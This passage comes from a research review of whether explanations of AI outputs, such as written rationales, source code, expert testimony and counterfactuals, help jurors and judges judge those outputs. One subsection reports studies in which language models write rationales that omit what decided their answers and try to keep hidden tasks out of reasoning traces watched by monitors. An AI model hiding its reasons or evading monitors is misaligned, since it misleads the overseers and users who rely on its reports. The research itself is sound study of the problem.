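| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 1 point | 65% |
| Chatbot with a menu | 90% | 87% | 3 points | 67% |
| Chatbot that returned to the person's reasons | 85% | 85% | 0 points | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 87% | 93% | −6 points | 63% |

Each person saw only about three wrong outputs, so chance could account for the differences in sensitivity. Chance is much less likely to account for the rise in agreement, which was large in all four groups that got explanations. The GPT-4 group was the worst at resisting bad advice. When their own first answer was right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 11% of the time on average, compared with 57% for people who got no explanation. They were also worse than the other groups that got explanations at identifying the facts that had mattered most to the model, although they spent an average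 of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for the group that got none.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a system better than they do. Exploring the tools may have made the advice seem well supported without helping people tell whether the applicant would repay. A newer language model would probably describe the tools' results more accurately, but it might also be more persuasive.

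### Two tasks with opposite results

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran three experiments, and explanations failed in two of them and worked well in the third. In the first experiment, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the model's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation didn't make them more accurate, but it raised their average confidence on a five-point scale, which was 3.66 alone, 3.61 with the answer, and 3.81 with the explanation.

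An experiment with 27 people could easily miss a modest benefit, but a larger one with 100 students and similar puzzles had much the same result. Unaided students got 24.6% right. Those who saw the model's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant difference between students who saw only the answer and those who also saw a written explanation, a heat map or the model's probabilities.

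In the third experiment, 80 students answered LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. The questions were chosen so that the model was right on six of the ten. Students who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read its explanations scored 72.5%, above the model's own 60%. Students who read the explanations followed the model's right answers more often (89.2% compared with 62.5%) and also replaced its wrong answers with correct ones more often (47.5% compared with 27.5%). If the explanations had only made students more compliant, they would have corrected the model's wrong answers less often.

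This is the best result for explanations in any of these experiments, but it needs replicating. Each group had only 20 students, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction, which suggests that at least one is a copying mistake. Explanations written by human experts, which Cohen and colleagues took from Bansal's study, produced a score of only 55.5%. Even with the model's explanations, students left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

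### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

This contrast fits the leading account of when explanations help. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can check each step of a written argument against the passage and may notice where one doesn't follow. A paragraph about rotating shapes is harder to use because she has to translate it back into the picture, and she may find it easier to work out the answer from scratch. The experiments also differed in their models and the quality of the explanations, so Cohen and colleagues could not isolate the cause.

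*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested the idea more directly, in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find the exit from a maze with advice from a simulated AI system. They could accept the answer, solve the maze themselves or use the explanation to check the answer. Solving a large maze took a long time, but if the explanation drew the route, they could follow the line to see whether it crossed a wall.

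Explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but made little difference in easy ones, where finding the exit took about as much effort as checking the explanation. Explanations that were hard to read helped less, and people relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right. These results make sense if people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to lose. If a model is wrong one time in five and following a wrong answer costs a participant 50 pence, accepting every answer costs her an average of 10 pence per answer, so even a perfect check is worth no more than 10 pence of effort to her.

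Adjudicators can check some outputs far more easily than others. If a language model cites a paragraph of an earlier judgment to support a claim, a tribunal member can read the paragraph. If a model flags a benefit claim because two records show different addresses, she can look at both records. But no explanation of a risk score lets a judge check whether the defendant will reoffend. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran experiments with real data in which the tasks included predicting reoffending. People could partly tell when the model was wrong, and explanations did not significantly change that.

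The face match against Martin Hale falls between these cases. The jurors can compare the camera frame with his photograph, but an explanation of the score doesn't make that comparison easier. It could, however, reveal that the match depended on spectacles or on the detective's brightening of the frame. That would give the jurors a reason to discount the match, though it wouldn't show whether Hale was the robber. Fok and Weld's account is therefore a little too strict for courts, where an adjudicator can use a flaw in the method even if she can't verify the answer.

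### Learning from mistakes

People might also learn, over many cases, which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked which experiments in the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis had told participants the correct answer after each decision. Only ten papers included any such feedback. A typical participant made 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and no way to find out how well the model was performing.

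People who got explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the person alone and the model alone by 0.31, while people who got both explanations and feedback did better by 0.30. The second estimate rests on 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect may be zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about them could account for the difference.

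If feedback does make explanations useful, most adjudicators will get too little of it to benefit. A juror usually decides one case and may never know for certain whether the verdict was right. A judge who sets bail finds out whether the people she released were rearrested, but not what the people she detained would have done. She could practice beforehand on old cases with known outcomes, though this would teach her about the model's record as well as its explanations.

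### Committing to a view first

Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the model's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried this with 199 people choosing ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. They also tested two other designs, one that made people wait for the advice and one that showed it only on request. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

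Committing to an answer first does not reliably protect people from a persuasive explanation. Everybody in the loan experiment committed first, yet those with the GPT-4 chatbot abandoned most of their correct answers when the model was wrong. The 27 students with the visual puzzles also committed first. When they disagreed with the model and it was wrong, they ended up with the correct answer 34% of the time, both before and after they saw the explanation. Neither experiment included people who didn't commit first, so committing may have reduced over-reliance somewhat, but plenty remained.

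A juror who has already formed a view will notice when the model's answer differs from hers. At least one of the answers must be wrong, but she still has to work out which. The students with the puzzles mostly relied on their own confidence. They switched to the model's answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 36% of the time when they were most sure. That is sensible only if people are more often right when they feel sure. An explanation that makes the model's answer easy to check can give people better grounds for choosing, so the two remedies probably work best together. In Hale's trial, the judge could have the jurors study the frame and his photograph before anyone tells them about the match.

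### From online participants to jurors and judges

Many of these experiments recruited crowdworkers online, and the meta-analyses differ on how much this matters. In the 2024 analysis, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.29 for crowdworkers and 0.14 for other participants, but that difference could be due to chance. The shortfall was 0.23 for both experts and non-experts. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers gained significantly less from AI help than other people did, although that finding is exploratory too. Experiments with crowdworkers may therefore somewhat understate how useful AI help would be to jurors.

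The maze experiments suggest that the higher stakes of a trial would make jurors check more, but only if they have something to check. Jurors also hear evidence for days and deliberate together. A juror who spots an error can point it out to the others, but a confident juror can also persuade the others to accept a wrong output. Experiments in which people make ten or thirty quick decisions alone can't show which would happen more often.

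Another difference could make jurors less careful. Experimenters need errors to study, so they often choose cases to make the model wrong 30% or 40% of the time. If a system used in court is wrong less often, each check is less likely to find an error, and people have less reason to check. The experiments are therefore better evidence that explanations can raise acceptance without improving judgment than of how often a real jury would follow a wrong output.

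Judges differ from crowdworkers in more ways than jurors do, because they have legal training, see many cases and usually have to give reasons. The results on birds and hotel reviews suggest that expertise helps when it is in the task itself. A judge may be very good at finding the weak step in a model's legal argument, but her training gives her no such advantage with a face match or a risk score.

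## Does a description of how the output was produced help?

Courts ask for a description of how an output was produced more often than for any other kind of explanation. The people who built and ran the system can provide this description through documents, source code or testimony, or the model can write its own. Descriptions from people have helped opposing experts find faults in software, but there is little evidence that they help jurors tell right outputs from wrong ones. Rationales written by a model mostly make people accept more of its outputs, whether right or wrong, and the reasons they give may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

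### What an expert can find in the code

Crime laboratories use software to interpret samples that mix several people's DNA. The program calculates how probable the laboratory's measurements would be if the suspect had contributed to the mixture and if he hadn't. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio. The larger the ratio, the more strongly the measurements support the claim that he contributed. The ratio depends on assumptions in the program, such as how often a test fails to detect some of a contributor's DNA.

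Prosecutors in New Jersey relied on one such program, TrueAllele, in a murder case against Corey Pickett. Police had swabbed a weapon, and the program found it likely that Pickett had contributed to the DNA on it, according to the digital-rights group EFF, which backed him in court. The New Jersey Appellate Division noted that the prosecution's expert had designed the program. Pickett's lawyers asked for its source code, the program as its programmers wrote it. The vendor called the code a trade secret, and the trial judge refused the request.

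In February 2021 the appeal court overturned that refusal in *State v. Pickett*. Judge Fasciale wrote that "software is not immune from error", as quoted in Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. According to Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021), the ruling let an independent expert, not a jury, examine the code before the hearing at which a judge would decide whether to admit the results.

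New York City's experience shows what such an expert might find. The city's medical examiner wrote its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in more than 1,300 criminal cases. Defence lawyers asked for years to have an expert review the code, without success until 2016, when a federal judge ordered the laboratory to show it to the defence in one case. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found an undisclosed function that dropped some of the DNA data from the calculation under certain conditions.

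*The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews et al., 2019) tested that function on samples from the laboratory's own validation study. It dropped data in 104 of the 439 samples and tended to make people whose DNA was not in a sample look more like contributors. A scientist who testified in good faith from the published description of the FST would therefore have described a different program from the one that produced the result. Cross-examination would probably not have exposed the difference, because the witness might not have known about it.

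The code would have been useless to a juror. An expert could learn from it only that the function existed. To learn how often the function mattered, Matthews and colleagues had to process hundreds of samples and count, which is closer to a validation study than to an explanation.

Source code is also less informative about a neural network than about a program like the FST. Programmers wrote the FST's rules by hand, so a reader could find the step that dropped data. The code of a face-matching network mostly specifies how to multiply and add millions of numbers set during training. Martin Hale's lawyer could read all of it without learning that the system gives too much weight to glasses. A working copy of the system would help her more, because her expert could also test it on photographs of other men in similar glasses.

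### What the police did with the photograph

Francisco Arteaga became the prime suspect in the 2019 armed robbery of a New Jersey phone shop after face recognition software matched his mugshot with grainy camera footage. He said he had never been to New Jersey, and the police had little other evidence against him. Mawla (2023), writing for the state's appeal court in *State v. Arteaga*, reversed a trial judge's refusal to order disclosure about the software and granted all thirteen items Arteaga had asked for. These included the source code, the system's error rates, the photograph the police had searched with, every edited copy of it and the ranking of the candidates. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024) reported that the ruling had not brought the major change reformers had hoped for.

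Other defendants began to ask for the same thirteen items. One was Tybear Miles, whom prosecutors had charged with a murder in Jersey City. An informant had picked out a man on video from a nearby street and given the police the man's Instagram username. An officer ran the profile picture through a face recognition system and wrote in his report that it produced "a positive match" for Miles. The prosecution later handed over what appear to be the results of two searches, each with ten candidates. Five different photographs of Miles took the first five places in one search, and he came eighth in the other.

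Fasciale, who had joined the New Jersey Supreme Court since *Pickett*, wrote for a unanimous court in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026) that judges should not apply the thirteen items as a checklist. The court required the prosecution to disclose which tools it had used and how, and said a fair trial would require at least that much in most cases. It did not require disclosure of the source code yet, because nobody had developed the evidence on the system's reliability and Miles conceded that he didn't know whether he needed the code.

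The prosecutors had argued that face recognition was only an investigative tool and that they would not use the match at trial. Fasciale answered that the details could still help Miles. They might weaken the identifications that witnesses made after the search, expose a careless investigation or point to another suspect.

These details are also much easier for a juror to use than source code. Anybody can see that "a positive match" is a misleading summary of a search that ranked seven candidates above the defendant. In Hale's case, a juror needs no training to understand that a detective brightened the frame, or to wonder why. But she can't work out from his account how much the brightening matters, and somebody has to test the system to find out.

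### What jurors make of expert testimony

*Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) reports an experiment on what happens when a witness describes the process to jurors, which pretrial disputes over disclosure don't show. Each of 569 mock jurors read testimony about an attempted robbery in which the only evidence against the defendant was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun from his car. In every version, a firearms examiner described comparing bullets under a microscope. Depending on the version, he concluded that the bullet came from the gun, that it did not, or that he couldn't tell.

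Some of the jurors also read about an algorithm that makes the same comparison. It reduces a 3D scan of the scratches on each bullet to a profile and calculates a match score between 0 and 1. The examiner reported the score, and one of the algorithm's developers then explained how the algorithm worked and what its limits were. The draft Rule 707 would ordinarily require roughly this evidence.

The extra testimony made no detectable difference to how reliable or credible jurors found the evidence, but the experiment was poorly suited to detecting one. Whatever they had read, 89% of jurors put the reliability of the examiner's comparison in the top two of seven categories, and 250 of the 259 who heard from the developer put his credibility in the top two. These high ratings left little room for an explanation to raise them. Rogers and Vanderplas compare the problem to an exam with a class average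 of 95, and they suggest that future versions of the experiment include tougher cross-examination about error rates and wrongful convictions.

Verdicts did vary with the examiner's conclusion. When he said the bullet matched, 62% of jurors voted to convict, compared with 7% when he couldn't tell and 5% when he ruled the gun out. Jurors who saw the match score gave much the same probabilities of guilt as jurors who didn't, so they showed no sign of mistaking the score for a probability, as someone might with Hale's 0.94. They did find the algorithm harder to follow than the microscope comparison. Seventeen of the 259 rated their understanding of the algorithm in the bottom two of five categories, whereas only one did so for the microscope comparison.

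Even without the ceiling, this design could not have shown whether the explanation helped, because the algorithm always agreed with the examiner and no juror saw a wrong match. To test sensitivity, an experiment would need some versions in which the algorithm made a mistake that jurors could notice from the developer's testimony.

An earlier fingerprint experiment by Garrett and colleagues, which Rogers and Vanderplas describe, suggests that jurors may also pay little attention to the strength of a result. The software's report gave the number of times more probable the similarity between two prints was if the same person had left both than if different people had. Jurors' estimates of how likely it was that the defendant had left the prints did not differ significantly whether that number was ten or 100,000.

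Explaining well seems to make a witness appear more expert. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three experiments in which 1,853 mock jurors read about a highway patrol officer on trial for murder. A witness explained "touch DNA", the traces that people leave on things they handle, and said that the DNA on the victim's car door was the officer's. Jurors gave a verdict and then rated how satisfying the explanation was from 1 to 7. In all three experiments, jurors who gave higher ratings also thought the witness more expert and voted guilty more often. Each extra point was associated with 1.88 times the odds of a guilty vote in the first experiment, 1.53 times in the second and 1.44 times in the third.

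These results don't show that satisfying explanations cause convictions. Jurors gave their verdicts first, so those who had just voted guilty may have rated the prosecution's best witness more favorably to match. In the third experiment, Gittings and colleagues tested causation directly by rewriting the testimony. They kept the content the same and the length almost the same, but made the witness speak hesitantly and casually and often say "like". Satisfaction fell from 6.06 to 5.67, and jurors thought the witness less expert, but verdicts didn't change significantly. The researchers found only an indirect link, in which the better delivery raised perceived expertise and jurors who perceived more expertise voted guilty more often.

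The change in delivery was small, and a witness who was very hard to follow might lose votes. But the result for perceived expertise is still worrying, because the clearer witness knew no more than the muddled one. If the vendor's engineer speaks well, the jurors in Hale's trial may think more highly of him without learning any more about the match.

### Does a written rationale report the model's reasons?

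A language model writes a rationale the way it writes anything else, by producing one likely piece of text after another. This process does not ensure that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. To test whether they are, researchers change the question in a way that pushes the model towards a particular answer, confirm that the answer changes, and then check whether the rationale mentions the change to the question.

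*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models chose A more often on new questions, including questions where it was wrong. Their rationales gave reasons why A was correct and almost never mentioned the pattern.

Many newer systems are reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working at length, in a reasoning trace, before they answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

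A trace is probably more informative when the model can't solve the problem without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) gave models hidden tasks that were too hard to do without writing out their reasoning, and the models had difficulty keeping those tasks out of what they wrote. These models are all several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. But the experiments do establish that a model can write a fluent, sensible rationale that leaves out what decided the answer.

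Adjudicators will often be a further step away from the computation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of the traces. In Hale's case, the language model that wrote about jaw lines and ears may have had no access to the face-matching network, and could have written the same paragraph by looking at the two photographs.

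Lay people often don't notice this gap. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions. Nine thought its explanations were at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. The three who rejected this idea outright all knew a lot about language models.

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people felt they best understood how an AI had reached its answer when they read an explanation that was not based on that process. Participants saw DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems and said whether the accompanying explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Responses were positive 56.5% of the time for R1's own reasoning traces and 83% of the time for explanations that a different model had written afterwards to defend the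 answer.

An unfaithful rationale can still contain a good argument. If a model's rationale for flagging a benefit claim cites mismatched addresses, a tribunal member can check the addresses, whatever led the model to flag the claim. But suppose the model flagged it only because the claimant also had a foreign surname, and doesn't flag other people's claims with the same discrepancy. The rationale would be accurate about the addresses but leave out the discrimination. The tribunal member therefore can't rely on the model's account of its reasons to decide whether the system treated the claimant fairly.

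### Accepting right and wrong answers

Four experiments measured how often people accepted right and wrong answers with different kinds of written explanation. The sensitivity figures in the table use the unrounded rates.

| Experiment | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
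| | Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| | Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 5 points |
| | Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 3 points |
| Mishra and colleagues | No explanation | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| | Explanation | 75% | 62% | 12 points |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| | Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| | Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
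| | Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |
| Warren and colleagues | Verdict and certainty only | 73% | 36% | 37 points |
| | Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| | Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points |

The differences between experiments mean little, because the tasks were so different. Kim and colleagues asked 308 people factual questions such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible than the right ones. This is why sensitivity was negative when people saw only the answer.

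Kim and colleagues produced the explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend, right or wrong. People rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right.

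The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise in acceptance of right advice, but it could easily explain the small change in acceptance of wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues warn against interpreting the gain in correct decisions as a better ability to spot bad advice.

Palod and colleagues asked people who had finished secondary school to judge a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most people with that level of schooling can't solve these problems. Half of the model's answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade without informing, and that only the two-sided explanation, which argued both for and against the answer, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.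 Their figures don't fully support this conclusion.

In the table, however, sensitivity was higher with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, and it was as high with traces as with two-sided explanations. People who read summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. But with 25 people in each group, each judging eight answers, even a 15-point difference in sensitivity between two groups could well be due to chance. The results are therefore compatible with most of these explanations having a real benefit, or with none of them having any.

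The two-sided explanation is still worth testing in a larger trial. People who saw it accepted 47% of wrong answers, the lowest rate, which matters most when accepting a wrong output is worse than rejecting a correct one. It also did fairly well among people who said they did not know how to solve the problem, as is true of most jurors faced with a technical output. They judged 57% of answers correctly with the two-sided explanation, 59% with the trace, 51% with the one-sided argument and 47% with the answer alone.

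People may rely too much on an output when they find its rationale helpful. When participants said that a reasoning trace had helped them understand the AI, they accepted 87% of its answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it hadn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A clear trace was little reason to trust an answer, but a confusing one was a useful warning, because traces that people found unhelpful more often belonged to wrong answers.

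### Giving people something to check

In Kim and colleagues' study, links to sources worked better than explanations. The links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference was statistically significant. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and of wrong answers by 9. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 80% of the time, about 65% of their decisions would be correct with sources alone and 69% with both. The extra four points would again come from accepting more answers, both right and wrong.

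Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When the model was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. The links also led to real and mostly accurate pages, which a language model does not always provide.

In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, the evidence was much easier to reach, because participants could open two documents in the same window as the verdict. About two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. The explanations seem to have partly replaced reading, since 83% of the group without explanations opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of the groups with them. The groups that read less were no worse at judging the verdicts. But every group had the documents,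 so the experiment can't show how people would have done with an explanation and no evidence.

An explanation can also give readers a reason to doubt the answer, if it contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues used twelve explanations of wrong answers, and three of them contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Some people evidently noticed the contradictions, but most still accepted the wrong answer. Having a lawyer point out the contradiction would probably help more than warning people to be careful.

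*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), a study of competitive quizzes, suggests that explanations citing evidence may help. Teams drawn from 23 experienced players gave an answer, saw answers and explanations from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, players were 12% more likely to switch from a wrong answer to a right one.

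That figure needs some caution because Gor and colleagues observed the games without assigning explanations at random, and systems that cite clues may also be better at answering. The players were also experts at the task, unlike jurors. Explanations accounted for only 4.4% of the times teams revised their answers. Teams mostly went by whether the two systems agreed (54.8%) or by what they knew themselves (35%).

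Gor and colleagues also examined which features of explanations were associated with right answers and which with players' choices. Explanations for right answers tended to show an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning, while players favoured explanations that contained quotations and repeated the question's wording. Citing evidence was the only feature that ranked near the top for both. A quotation is easy to add to a bad explanation, so it helps only if somebody checks that it supports the answer.

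The rationale in Hale's case, that the jaw line and the ears correspond, does give the jurors something to check. They can compare the robber's ears with Hale's if the frame shows them. If the frame is too dark to show any ears, the jurors will know that the rationale is wrong, though the match might still be right.

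## Does it help to show what would have changed the output?

A counterfactual explanation reports the result of a test on the model, unlike the model's written rationale. Counterfactuals can help people contest a decision, and they can expose an output that depends on a small detail. But there is little evidence that they help adjudicators tell right outputs from wrong ones. When researchers showed counterfactuals to eight sitting judges, the judges first misread them and then disregarded them.

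### The nearest input with a different output

Suppose a model *f* receives an input *x* and gives the output *y*. A counterfactual explanation identifies another input, *x*′, for which the model gives a different output, *y*′. Many inputs would do that, so the usual definition picks the nearest one:

> minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*′

Here *d* measures the distance between two inputs, and the explanation is the difference between *x* and *x*′. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if they earned £45,000.

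If the input is a handful of simple facts, a computer can try every combination. For larger models, Wachter and colleagues search for the input *x*′ that minimises λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′). The first term grows as the model's output *f*(*x*′) gets further from the target *y*′, and the second grows as *x*′ gets further from the real input *x*. The computer raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

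Somebody has to choose the distance measure *d*, and the choice can change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and LSAT score. They then took a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 39 and asked what would have brought the prediction down to the average. With a plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 1.5 and almost the same LSAT score. Grades span a much smaller range than LSAT scores, so a big drop in grades counted as a short distance. When the researchers divided each change by how much that feature typically varies, the answer was an LSAT score of 34 and no change in grades. For another student, the first measure produced an impossible grade average of −1.6.

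Counterfactuals are even harder to use with photographs, because changes too small to see can make an image-recognition network give a completely different answer. The nearest *x*′ to the robber's frame might look identical to it, and a juror would learn only that the system is easy to fool. Wachter and colleagues thought that counterfactuals for images needed more research before anyone could rely on them. The analyst in Hale's case avoids the problem by testing a change that people can understand instead of searching for the smallest one.

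### The case for counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues argued that an explanation should help the person affected understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and that none of these requires knowing how the model works inside. A refused borrower who learns that a higher income would have got her the loan can start by checking the income the lender recorded, instead of every record it holds. The EU Court of Justice has since accepted that such an explanation may be enough.

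Companies also have less reason to resist, because a counterfactual discloses neither the model's code nor other customers' data. Wachter and colleagues wrote that counterfactuals are less likely to reveal trade secrets, provided there is a limit on how many the company must supply, though supporters sometimes say they reveal none. With enough counterfactuals, a rival could work out the weights of a simple scoring tool.

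They also note that a counterfactual describes what a system believes, "which need not reflect reality". Their example is somebody who thinks a man is trustworthy because he is a Capricorn. This person would think otherwise if the man had another star sign, but that is no evidence for astrology.

### One score, three explanations

A hypothetical tool estimates whether a defendant will miss court if released before trial. It gives 2 points for each missed court date, 1 for a pending charge and 1 for being under 23, and labels anyone with 4 or more points "high" risk. A 21-year-old with one missed date and a pending charge scores 4.

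| Single change | New score | New label |
|---|---|---|
| No missed court date | 2 | Not high |
| No pending charge | 3 | Not high |
| Aged 23 instead of 21 | 3 | Not high |

All three explanations are true. Each changes one fact, so the definition doesn't settle which is nearest, and someone must choose which to report. The missed date makes the label sound like the defendant's own fault, and his age makes it sound arbitrary. The pending charge might be the most useful to him if the court has since dismissed it. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals, which here would mean all three.

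Even the full list leaves out the weights. A judge who hears only about the pending charge could easily conclude that it mattered most, although the missed date counted for twice as much. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people on what various explanations did and didn't show. Counterfactuals were harder to understand than feature importance scores but less likely to lead people to conclusions the explanation didn't support. People who drew such conclusions tended to be overconfident in them.

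*Explanation Navigator* (2026) gives an example of the mistake. Four participants assumed that if a feature had to increase to change the result, it must have counted against the applicant. But an applicant's above-average salary may have helped her, even if a higher one might have got her the loan.

The list does show that the first defendant would lose the "high" label if a single entry in his record were wrong. A 30-year-old with three missed dates and a pending charge is also "high", with a score of 7, but he would keep the label because removing the charge or any one of the missed dates leaves him at 5 or more. With a tool this simple, a judge could see the same thing from the scores and the list of points. Counterfactuals are more useful when the model is too complicated for that.

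### What eight judges did with them

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues showed counterfactuals to eight state court judges in two US states. The judges averaged 16 years on the bench, and all worked in districts that used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record to calculate one score for the risk of a new arrest and another for the risk of missing court. A locally agreed table converts the scores into a recommendation.

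The researchers adapted fictional defendants from real cases in an Iowa county. For each one, a judge saw the charge, the record and a recommendation on a scale from A (release without conditions) to F (no release, or a money bond with the strictest conditions), then decided while thinking aloud. The judge then saw single changes to the record that would each have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, and could revise the decision. Sessions lasted about an hour, and judges completed an average of 4.4 cases.

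All eight judges at first mistook the counterfactuals for new facts about the defendant, even though they had read a tutorial and answered questions about how to read them. One said "he's only got one failure to appear" about a defendant whose record showed two missed court dates. Others asked what the hypothetical pending charge was for, which didn't affect the tool's output. Lists that included both better and worse versions of the record caused the most trouble, since a record can't have become both, and one judge declared an impasse.

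When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges generally went back to their original decisions. One asked the question that became the paper's title. Another said the exercise had left them more convinced that they had been right.

One judge did see some use for counterfactuals. If a single fact moved the recommendation several steps, this judge would wonder about "the underlying math" and ask someone to explain it. The judge also said such a jump would raise a concern that the original recommendation was not restrictive enough. Sensitivity to one fact is a reason to give a recommendation less weight, but it doesn't by itself favour detention. The judge also suggested using counterfactuals to decide what to ask about in court, such as whether someone who missed a court date years ago had since been through treatment.

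After the first four judges, Yacoby and colleagues added a live presentation on what counterfactuals mean and how a judge might use them. For instance, if the tool treats 22-year-olds and 23-year-olds differently, a judge who thinks the age difference is unimportant can adjust the recommendation. The second four judges could explain the idea back to the researchers, but they behaved like the first four when given actual cases.

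### Was it their legal training?

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training got in the way. Law students learn to ask what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, such as whether the plaintiff in a negligence case would still have been hurt if the defendant had taken more care. The counterfactuals in the study instead changed a record that the defendant could no longer do anything about, to show how the tool worked. A judge deciding about the actual defendant may find that irrelevant.

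This is plausible, but another of their examples is evidence against it. In discrimination cases, courts regularly ask whether a manager would have made the same decision about an employee of a different race or gender. That question also changes a fixed fact about one person to learn how someone else decides. The reasoning is nearly the same if the PSA takes the manager's place. The judges might have done better if the researchers had asked them how far they trusted the recommendation. Instead, the researchers asked whether the judges wanted to change their decisions about the defendant, which may have suggested that the facts were different.

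People without legal training may react similarly. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022) describes an app that suggested a serious illness and explained that it would have suggested migraine if the patient's scalp and jaw hadn't hurt. The researchers suspected that participants noticed only that the scalp and jaw hurt, and that they wondered about other causes, such as a stroke.

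The judges may also have cared too little about the recommendation to want it explained. Several said they looked mainly at the charge and the record, and one reported never looking at the PSA material when deciding cases in court. But people often underestimate how much an algorithm influences them, and judges have a professional reason to understate that influence.

With only eight judges, a result of eight out of eight would be compatible with just 63% of all judges reacting the same way, even if the researchers had picked the eight at random. Instead, they approached judges directly and through other participants. They also tested only one layout, and the decisions didn't affect whether anyone went to jail. The study is good evidence that experienced judges can misread counterfactuals even after instruction. It can't show whether counterfactuals would improve decisions, because the researchers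 didn't score the decisions as right or wrong.

### Larger experiments with lay people

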